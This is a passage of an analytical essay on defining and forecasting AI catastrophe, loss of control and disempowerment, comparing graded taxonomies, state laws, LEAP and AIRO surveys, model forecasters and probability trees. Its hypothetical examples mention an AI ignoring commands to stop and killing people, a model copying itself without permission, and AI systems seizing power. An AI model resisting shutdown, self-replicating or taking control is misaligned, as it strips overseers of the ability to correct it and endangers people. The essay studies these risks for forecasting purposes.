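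Four of the 12 end in human extinction. Two involve engineered pandemics and two the disruption of critical infrastructure. The others describe a war, a cyberattack, an economic crisis and the manipulation of people. The researchers plotted each one by severity (how many people it affects and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to stop the harm), and proposed three degrees:

| Degree | Meaning | Scenarios |
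|---|---|---|
| Deviation | Limited harm that is easy to contain, below about $1.4 billion | 0 |
| Bounded loss of control | Great harm that people can contain, possibly at great cost | 8 |
| Strict loss of control | Permanent harm of the greatest severity, such as extinction | 4 |

The lower boundary comes from a 2011 US government risk assessment, which counted a cyberattack on data as a national-level event if it caused losses of at least $1 billion. Stix and colleagues adjusted that figure for inflation. They propose using "loss of control" only for events above that boundary, so deleting the database would count as a deviation.

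The study shows that researchers who describe a loss of control in detail mostly have large but survivable disasters in mind. It gives much less support for the exact boundaries, which Stix and colleagues don't present as precise. The least costly of the 12 scenarios costs about $30 billion, so any lower boundary between $1.4 billion and $30 billion would have sorted the scenarios the same way. The upper boundary is only illustrative, because Stix and colleagues found no numerical definition of existential catastrophe to use.

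Stix and colleagues also used the same economic estimate for both axes of the graph, because the scenarios rarely gave enough detail to measure persistence separately. A brief disaster and a lasting one with the same total cost would therefore appear at the same point, even though persistence is supposed to distinguish them.

Economic damage also determined which scenarios were included. This favors extinction, whose economic damage is easy to estimate, over outcomes such as Greenblatt's peaceful takeover, in which the economy grows. Stix and colleagues leave disempowerment out of the study because it is so uncertain. FRI's researchers had also struggled to define a takeover, and the graded definition avoids that difficulty without solving it.

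### Using a definition for another purpose

The $1.4 billion boundary is reasonable for national emergency planning but would be a poor guide to the state laws. SB 53 requires developers to report a "loss of control" that causes death or injury, without defining the phrase. Suppose an AI system ignores commands to stop and kills two people before someone disconnects it. If regulators used Stix and colleagues' definition, this would be only a deviation, and the developer might not have to report it. Even 51 deaths could be a deviation. At $10 million of damage per death, the total is $510 million, well below the boundary, although SB 53 treats a risk of that many deaths as catastrophic.

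Small failures are also useful as warnings, and Stix and colleagues acknowledge that some deviations may be "canaries in the coal mine" for worse events. It therefore makes sense for an agency that collects incident reports to use a broad definition and for one that plans evacuations to use a narrow one. Definitions already vary this way across other industries, where "loss of control" can mean a skid in car safety, a departure from the intended flight path in aviation, and a missing radioactive source in nuclear regulation. Stix and colleagues conclude that these definitions are too varied to help with AI. They do suggest, however, that the same words can have different meanings without much confusion when everyone knows which decision is at stake.

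A probability based on a legal definition could mislead people in the same way. If a company published a 3% yearly chance that its model would contribute to a catastrophe as defined by SB 53, a headline might call this a 3% chance of AI catastrophe, and many readers would think of extinction. LEAP's experts thought its smaller event (50 deaths or $100 billion in damage) was about 30 times as likely by 2050 as the death of a tenth of humanity.

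Even LEAP's smaller event differs from the one in the state laws, because its money threshold is 100 times as high and it doesn't count injuries. The state laws, however, cover only certain models and kinds of conduct. If a frontier model running a hospital's equipment killed 60 patients by mistake, the risk of that accident would probably not be "catastrophic", because the model would not have helped with a weapon, committed one of the listed crimes or evaded control. A war that began with the US government's lawful use of AI would also fall outside the definition, however many people it killed. Someone estimating the total danger from AI would want to include both kinds of event.

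The spread of California's wording supports the idea that people agree on a definition more easily once they know its purpose. Three states adopted nearly the same definition in just over nine months. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the result a de facto national compliance standard. But New York's governor pushed for California's text, and Illinois could copy an existing law, so the agreement is only weak evidence that 50 casualties is the right threshold. It mostly shows that a common definition was politically possible and that companies can now use one definition in all three states.

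### What remains unagreed

Eight months after the memo on risk tiers, the same Oxford initiative published *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026), a paper about problems that any such standard would face. It covers the risk management process from planning to mitigation. The unresolved stages include setting criteria for acceptable risk, estimating likelihood and severity, and deciding whether to accept a risk and deploy a system. Seven of the paper's 29 authors also worked on the memo.

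They sort the problems by what stands in the way of solving them: scientists disagree, new AI practices conflict with established risk management, or people agree on what to do but don't do it well. The distinction is useful because a common definition can't fix all three. For example, a company that ignores its own sensible tiers needs an auditor, and Illinois will require annual audits from 2028.

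Even the word "risk" has competing definitions. ISO 31000, a general standard for organizations, defines it as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, whether good or bad. A company that followed this standard could list a delayed product launch as a risk alongside a pandemic. ISO/IEC Guide 51, which deals with safety, defines risk as the probability and severity of harm, and Article 3 of the EU AI Act uses a definition close to that one. Ziosi and colleagues give priority to the safety definition because they are concerned with harm to people.

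Safety assessments normally start from a system's intended use, and how to describe that use is another open problem. The maker of a medical device can state what it is for, but people use a general-purpose model for thousands of things its developer never planned. Most existing AI standards predate such models and cover narrower systems.

Ziosi and colleagues deliberately propose no solutions and don't claim that their list of problems is complete. They also warn that a stage with few listed problems isn't necessarily free of serious ones, since researchers may not yet understand it well enough to identify them.

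## Question sets that report several outcomes

Survey designers can make forecasts comparable without agreeing on a single definition of catastrophe. They can ask about several outcomes and keep the wording of each the same across surveys, so readers can use the outcome that matters to them. FRI has come closest to doing this, keeping one threshold since 2022 and later adding smaller disasters, more dates and a question about disempowerment.

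### One threshold since 2022

The threshold, the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, comes from FRI's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with FRI, reports that 80 superforecasters and 89 experts took part in four stages. They forecast catastrophe and extinction separately, revised their forecasts in teams, and could win prizes for good explanations.

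The superforecasters ranked AI and nuclear weapons differently depending on the outcome. They thought nuclear weapons were almost twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe by 2100 (4% compared with 2.13%), but AI was about ten times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction. A civil defense agency and a foundation that works only against extinction could therefore reasonably prioritize different dangers based on the same results.

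Forecasters on Metaculus had used nearly the same threshold since October 2018. Their forecast of an AI catastrophe by 2100 rose from 3.06% in June 2022 to 6.16% in September 2023. Over the same period, their forecast of near extinction, a fall in population of at least 95%, rose from 1.56% to 3.39%. Both forecasts roughly doubled, so the rise appears with either outcome.

Even "10% within five years" has more than one meaning. The world has about 8.2 billion people. Ordinary causes kill roughly 300 million of them every five years, and about 650 million babies are born. The number of extra deaths that AI must cause depends on what the judges count:

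- about 500 million, if ordinary deaths also count toward the 10%
- about 820 million, if only deaths due to AI count
- about 1.2 billion, if the population itself has to fall by 10%, as on Metaculus, and births continue as usual

LEAP's 2026 question is whether more than 10% of the people alive at the start of the five-year period will have died by the end of it. This excludes the third reading, because births no longer offset deaths, but the other two readings are still possible.

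### LEAP's panel and its range of outcomes

FRI launched LEAP in June 2025. Murphy and colleagues recruited 339 experts whom policymakers would likely consult, including highly cited AI scientists, prominent economists, technical staff at leading AI companies and policy specialists. Superforecasters and members of the public also take part. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys. Experts explained their forecasts in 92 words on average. Computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists gave similar answers, so a slightly different mix of professions would probably not have changed those results much.

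By its ninth survey, LEAP was asking about harms of very different sizes. The experts' median forecast for 2050 was 62% for the smaller event (50 deaths or $100 billion in damage) and 2% for a global catastrophe caused by AI. Any such catastrophe would also meet the lower threshold, so someone who gave both median forecasts would expect a global catastrophe in only about one in 31 of the cases where the lower threshold is met.

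The panelists' reasons help explain the drop. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, panelists most often expected the smaller event to come from AI errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks, followed by military systems. A failed power grid could easily kill 50 people but seems very unlikely to kill 820 million. Some panelists also expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules before a larger one happened. If so, the smaller event is a poor warning sign of the larger one and might even make it less likely.

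Which group gives the higher probability also depends on how severe the event is. The superforecasters put the smaller event at 70%, above the experts, but in the 2022 tournament superforecasters were much less worried than experts about a global catastrophe. The people and dates differ, but the claim that superforecasters are relaxed about AI should be limited to the largest disasters.

LEAP includes at least one outcome that involves neither deaths nor money. Panelists forecast how many of the ten largest economies the Economist Intelligence Unit, a research company, will classify as authoritarian. Two qualify now, China and Russia, and the median expert expects about the same number in 2040, without any assumption about AI progress. This count reflects losses of political freedom without requiring anyone to equate them to a number of deaths, though it doesn't measure whether AI has taken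 control.

The life insurer from the earlier example could use LEAP's date of 2030, and property insurers could use the smaller event. A health ministry planning for a disaster that kills a million people would find little it could use, because the survey's two thresholds are so far apart.

### How AIRO works

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) covers more of that gap by asking AI models for forecasts. It launched in September 2026 with the four highest-scoring eligible models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, with at most one per model family: GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.5 Pro, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5. According to the project page, the forecasts run every week. Each model chooses its own web searches, reads the results, and submits probabilities with a short explanation and its main sources.

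FRI publishes each model's forecast and the unweighted median of the four forecasts. The forecast horizons range from six months to 2100. Besides global catastrophes, the models forecast the total harm from incidents such as human-caused epidemics, cyberattacks and misaligned AI, at several levels of severity. They also forecast how the risks would change if AI became more capable than expected.

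A separate question covers "AI-enabled human disempowerment", so readers don't have to guess how much disempowerment the catastrophe figure includes. The phrase could cover both a small group of people using AI to seize power and AI systems seizing power themselves. A foundation that works on controlling AI systems would want a separate figure for each.

The headline result is a 6% chance by 2050 of a global catastrophe with AI as the "proximate cause", three times the LEAP experts' 2%. The models and the experts also forecast catastrophes from any cause. Subtracting one median from the other gives a rough figure for everything except AI:

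| | AIRO, 2050 | LEAP experts, 2050 | AIRO, 2100 | LEAP experts, 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any cause | 8.5% | 4.2% | 19% | 10% |
| AI | 6% | 2% | 12.3% | 5% |
| Remainder | 2.5% | 2.2% | 6.7% | 5% |

For 2050, the models' estimates are close to the experts' for nuclear war, natural pandemics and every other cause except AI, which accounts for almost all of the difference between them. A survey with questions only about AI could not have ruled out the possibility that the models' estimates were more pessimistic for every cause.

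The models' forecasts also differ from one another, ranging for 2050 from 1.5% (Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra). AIRO's figure is the median of the four forecasts, about 6%, which is the average of the middle two. Neither of those can be above 7.5%, so both must be at least about 4.5%, well above Opus 5's forecast. If a newer model replaced Opus 5 and its forecast was in line with the majority, AIRO's figure could rise by up to 1.5 percentage points without any new information about the world.

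### What a death costs

AIRO's thresholds for incidents count deaths, illness and economic damage together. The Forecasting Research Institute gives the example of 100,000 deaths or $220 billion in damage, which equates one death with $2.2 million in damage. Other thresholds that combine deaths and money imply very different values per death.

| | Deaths | Money | Money per death |
|---|---|---|---|
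| Saeri and colleagues, catastrophic level | 1 million | $100 billion | $100,000 |
| AIRO, example threshold | 100,000 | $220 billion | $2.2 million |
| California, New York and Illinois laws | 50 (including serious injuries) | $1 billion | $20 million |
| LEAP, smaller event | 50 | $100 billion | $2 billion |

The highest value is 20,000 times the lowest. Saeri and colleagues and LEAP's designers may not have meant that the two sides of their thresholds were equally bad, but the ratio of damage to deaths still determines what respondents are forecasting. A disaster will usually cause $100 billion in damage long before it causes a million deaths, so respondents to the MIT study are mostly forecasting financial damage at the catastrophic level. In LEAP's smaller event, 50 deaths will usually come first.

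AIRO's rate is more balanced, but it includes several moral judgments. One is the price of $2.2 million per death. US government agencies usually value preventing a death at more than $10 million, which would make $220 billion equal to fewer than 22,000 deaths. Agencies in poorer countries use much lower figures, so $2.2 million may be a reasonable compromise for the whole world. A single rate also treats losses to shareholders as equal to the same losses to poor farmers, who might starve as a result. And it assumes that the hundred-thousandth death is as bad as the first, although a disaster that overwhelms a country's hospitals may be worse than many small ones with the same total.

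The rate of $2.2 million per death stops making sense for the largest disasters. The deaths of a tenth of humanity would equal about $1,800 trillion, more than ten times what the world produces in a year. AIRO avoids this problem by defining a global catastrophe by deaths alone.

For smaller disasters, a combined threshold takes away information that people need. If the probability of "100,000 deaths or $220 billion" is 20%, a hospital planner can't tell whether to prepare for an epidemic or for a cyberattack that kills nobody. The planner would need the probability of the deaths, P(D), and a property insurer the probability of the damage, P(M). The two are connected by:

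P(D or M) = P(D) + P(M) − P(D and M)

AI models could forecast all four quantities every week with little extra work, and anyone who rejected the exchange rate could then ignore the combined figure.

Combined thresholds also make AIRO harder to compare with the Forecasting Research Institute's own work. In the institute's study of biological weapons, the median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if language models reached certain abilities. AIRO's example threshold uses the same number of deaths but can also be met by damage alone, so the two probabilities would refer to different events.

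Counting total harm instead of single events raises another difficulty. A commenter on LessWrong pointed out that if self-driving cars replaced nearly all human drivers and were a thousand times safer, they would still kill more than a thousand people a year. The definition has to cover whether those deaths count as harm from AI, when over a million other people would have died without it.

### Can models stand in for experts?

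The case for using models rests mainly on their record on short-range questions. FRI reports that a model matched superforecasters on ForecastBench, its forecasting test, in July 2026. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that in a separate contest on Metaculus, ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.935). In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had won by about 20 points.

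Nobody has a comparable record for catastrophes in 2050. Even for the 2022 tournament, only 38 of the 172 questions have known answers, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Those questions cover subjects such as renewable energy and AI test scores.

The best evidence on how models answer a question about existential risk comes from *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026). Kauk gave 241 models the broader question from Grace's survey of AI researchers, about extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. He kept the wording identical, so the models' answers can be compared directly with the researchers'.

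| | 241 models | 1,321 AI researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 10.0% | 5% |
| Mean | 10.2% | 16.2% |
| Middle 90% of answers | 3.5% to 15.8% | 0% to 70% |
| Standard deviation | 4.6 points | 23.0 points |

The median model gives a higher probability than the median researcher, but the mean is higher among researchers. The two groups differ more in spread, and replacing the researchers with models would show a consensus around 10% that doesn't exist among people.

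Kauk thinks the models' answers are unlikely to be independent judgments. The answers plausibly echo what people have written, including published surveys. Surveys, experts or forecasters were mentioned in 18% of the models' explanations. AIRO's models search the web, so they can also find LEAP's results and, unless FRI blocks them, AIRO's own earlier forecasts.

Shared sources greatly reduce the benefit of asking several models. If n forecasters have equally large errors and every pair's errors have a correlation of ρ, averaging them is only as good as averaging this many independent forecasters:

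n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

If the correlation between models is 0.8, four models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones, and 241 models to only 1.25. The real correlation is unknown, but all four of AIRO's original models come from two companies, OpenAI and Anthropic. Adding weaker models wouldn't help. In the Metaculus contest, a team of all 274 bots lost to the professionals by 12 points.

Human experts may also repeat one another's estimates. The background material for the 2022 tournament listed seven earlier estimates of AI risk, and four of them were 5%. Experts aren't always a reliable standard for judging models. LEAP's median expert expected AI to score 75% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by 2030. Benjamin Todd reports in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) that models had reached 94% by September 2026. The same underestimate of AI progress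 could partly explain the experts' lower forecasts of catastrophe.

Kauk also found that more expensive models gave higher estimates, from about 7% for the cheapest to 13% for the most expensive. AIRO's weekly forecast uses the most capable models, so its figures could drift upward as new models join even if the world is no more dangerous. Weekly figures could also shift by chance, because only about half of the variation in Kauk's single answers reflected lasting differences between models and settings, and the rest was chance variation between runs. Averaging five runs raised the share due to lasting differences to 85%.

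Models are a good way to forecast the dates and severities that experts don't have time for, as long as readers see the models' forecasts alongside the experts' rather than in place of them. AIRO and LEAP use the same 10% threshold, so readers can already check how far their forecasts differ.

### A precedent from medicine

Medical researchers had a similar problem with clinical trials. If one trial of an arthritis drug measured pain and another measured swollen joints, nobody could combine the results. Researchers in many fields have therefore agreed on a core outcome set, a short list of outcomes that every trial of a condition should measure and report. Researchers can still measure other outcomes and choose one of those as the main test of whether the treatment works.

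The core set for rheumatoid arthritis dates from the early 1990s. It includes pain, tender and swollen joints, physical function, overall assessments by the patient and the doctor, and a blood test for inflammation. Kirkham, Clarke and Williamson, writing in the BMJ in 2017, found that about four in five completed drug trials with available results had reported the full set. Regulators in Europe and the United States had recommended similar outcomes, which probably helped. For other conditions, researchers have often ignored the core sets. A 2021 review by Hughes, Clarke and Williamson found that uptake ranged from almost none for some to about 80% for rheumatoid arthritis.

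A core outcome set largely avoids the objection that different decisions need different probabilities, because it adds to what researchers measure without restricting it. The record on uptake suggests that publishing a list isn't enough, and that funders or regulators have to ask for it. Few organizations run large surveys on AI catastrophe, so an agreement among even a handful of them would cover much of the field. At present, the projects that share the 10% threshold are mostly FRI's own, and Saeri and colleagues chose a lower one even though they knew about it.

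The comparison with medicine is limited because a shared pain measure lets researchers compare facts about patients across trials, while a shared survey question lets them compare only opinions. A core set would show whether AI experts in two countries disagree, but not which of them is right.

A shared forecasting question also has to specify the format of the answer. In a survey connected with the 2022 tournament, the public's median estimate of extinction risk was 5% when people answered in percentages, and about 1 in 15 million when they answered in odds and saw examples of very unlikely events. Two surveys that define extinction identically could therefore still produce results that differ by a factor of about 750,000.

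### Question clusters

In *Superforecasting* (2015), Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner suggest approaching a large question through a cluster of small ones. No single answer would be much evidence about the large question, but the answers together might be. McCaslin and colleagues tested a more formal version of this idea, FRI's conditional trees, on AI risk. They measured how much answering each small question would change a forecast of extinction.

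To see how a cluster works, suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 10% chance that people will lose control of AI by 2050 and picks three events that could happen by 2030.

| Event by 2030 | Probability if people will lose control | Probability if they won't | Factor if it happens | Factor if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testers catch a leading model running copies of itself without permission | 40% | 20% | 2 | 0.75 |
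| A major army lets AI choose and attack targets without approval | 30% | 15% | 2 | 0.82 |
| AI systems run most of a large bank's trading unsupervised | 50% | 40% | 1.25 | 0.83 |

1. A 10% probability is the same as odds of 1 to 9.
2. If all three events happen, the forecaster multiplies the odds by 2 × 2 × 1.25 = 5. The new odds are 5 to 9, or about 36%.
3. If none happens, the factors multiply to about 0.51, and the probability falls to 5.4%.

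Multiplying the factors is valid only if the three events are independent once the forecaster knows whether people will lose control. If all three only reflect fast AI progress, the second and third add little, and the right answer could be as low as 18%, the result of using only the first factor.

A cluster of questions is useful to people who face different decisions, since a defense ministry can follow the second event and a bank regulator the third. Two organizations can also compare their forecasts of these events without agreeing on what "losing control" means. But they may still disagree about what the answers imply, as FRI's participants did about models that could copy themselves.

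Small questions also expire when events settle them. In LEAP's early surveys, the median expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve or substantially help solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous problems in mathematics. In September 2026, as Live Science reported, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to one of them that AI agents had found. This made the forecasters easier to judge, but a cluster that relied on the question would now need a new one, and its new results would not be comparable with the old ones.

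### Probability trees

Another approach lets each person build an estimate from parts. In 2026 a team at AI Safety Camp, a research program, released a website with a tree of ways that AI could lead to disaster. Herrington explains in *We made a map of the doom debate* that users first name the danger, such as "everyone dies", and the timeframe. They then divide the future into worlds where AI makes the danger more likely and worlds where it doesn't, and the site combines the two cases using the law of total probability. Further branches divide the AI worlds by whether most of the danger comes from one AI or several, whether a single dangerous AI has an internal model of the danger it is causing, and whether it expects that danger to occur.

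The site also calculates how much the total changes when each estimate changes. Suppose a user gives a 60% chance that AI makes the danger more likely, and puts the danger at 20% in those worlds and 2% in the others. The total is 12.8%. Raising the 20% by ten points would add six points to the total, while raising the 60% by ten points would add only 1.8. This user should spend more time refining the 20% estimate than the 60% estimate.

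To compare two people, the site replaces one of the first person's numbers with the second person's and recalculates the first person's total. In Herrington's example, one person puts the risk from several competing AIs at 10% and the other at 15%. Accepting the higher figure would raise the first person's total by 2.2 points. That is 44% of the five-point difference, so the first person gives about a 44% chance to a world with several dangerous AIs. The two people could not learn either figure from their totals alone.

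Users of a question set still have to agree on its branches. One commenter thought it irrelevant whether the AI has an internal model of the danger, and wanted questions about how fast AI will improve, whether present alignment methods will keep working and how governments will react. Another cared most about whether countries sign a treaty to ban dangerous AI. In reply to a similar complaint, Herrington said that some parts of any shared structure will be meaningless to some people and essential to others.

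The basic tree has no branch for a treaty or a delayed release, so the site does little to answer the decision objection. *It's dangerous to calculate p(doom) alone! Take this*, a calculator for building such trees from scratch, proposes a game that would go further. Players would choose policies that change particular numbers in somebody's tree, and would win if the total fell below a target. The result would depend entirely on the tree's author, but players would at least learn what that author expects each policy to do.

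Work on a tree can also stall over definitions. One member of the AI Safety Camp project wrote many drafts of a tree that began with "dangerous AI occurs". It grew to more than a dozen branches, and each led to another argument about words, such as whether an AI that is indifferent to people counts as misaligned. The member concluded that giving a probability to a definition only expresses intuition in mathematical form. "Indifference is a kind of misalignment" is a choice about how to use a word, so no future event could make it true or false.

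The same person then built a separate tree that defines doom as AI making conditions worse faster than people can correct them. This definition doesn't require choosing a death toll. But it also covers a slow decline that kills few people, and a probability based on it can't be compared with anyone else's.

The calculator's developer suggested a simpler approach, giving every competing definition its own place in the tree and letting users connect the ones they care about. That would have separated Alice's disempowerment from Bob's extinction. But the calculator can't express correlations. If a user gave 5% for extinction and 30% for disempowerment and connected them with "or", the calculator would treat them as independent and produce 33.5%. If the user thinks extinction would happen only after a takeover, the total should be 30%.

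The website has a similar problem. Changing a label changes only the text, so someone who switches the danger from "existential catastrophe" to "everyone dies" has to remember to change every number as well.

### The costs of asking for more

Asking about several outcomes, dates and conditions makes a survey long. Five outcomes at four dates under three conditions require 60 probabilities. LEAP's median expert spent 44 minutes on a survey, which would leave 44 seconds for each probability and no time to explain any of them.

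Some participants in the 2022 tournament complained about its length. One superforecaster, Peter McCluskey, thought the discussion was spread too thinly over dozens of questions and would have preferred to focus on a few central disagreements. Another participant saw people give an event a higher probability by 2030 than by 2050, which is impossible. These anecdotes are consistent with tired or careless respondents. Survey software could catch impossible probabilities like these automatically.

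Organizers can also split the questions among respondents. If every LEAP expert answered the shared questions and a random third answered each of the others, each of those other questions would still get about 113 answers. The random error on those questions would be about 1.7 times as large. Trees are harder to split this way because each person's total depends on their answers for all the branches.

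Publishing several numbers also lets journalists choose one. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* said of the 2022 tournament only that it had put the chance of extinction by AI this century "near 3 per cent". That was the experts' median, which was eight times the superforecasters' figure.

FRI itself made a similar simplification when it announced AIRO, presenting Amodei's loosely defined 25% as the chance of human extinction, as Shendruk also did. Before a survey, organizations can decide which results they will always publish together, much as medical researchers register a trial's main outcome in advance. This can reduce the problem, but others may still repeat only some of the results.

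The hardest drawback to avoid is that early choices about which outcomes to measure tend to last. The original core set for rheumatoid arthritis did not include fatigue. Patients later told researchers that it was among the worst parts of the disease, but the international group that maintains the set did not recommend until 2007 that all trials measure it where possible. In the 2022 tournament, FRI asked about deaths but not disempowerment, so there is no forecast of disempowerment from that year to compare with AIRO's.

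Designers can change a question without losing the whole series if, at least once, they ask the old and new versions at the same time, each to a randomly chosen half of the panel. If the old wording produced 2% and the new one 3%, readers could roughly connect the two series. FRI could do the same with AIRO by running the old set of models alongside the new one for a few weeks whenever it replaces a model.
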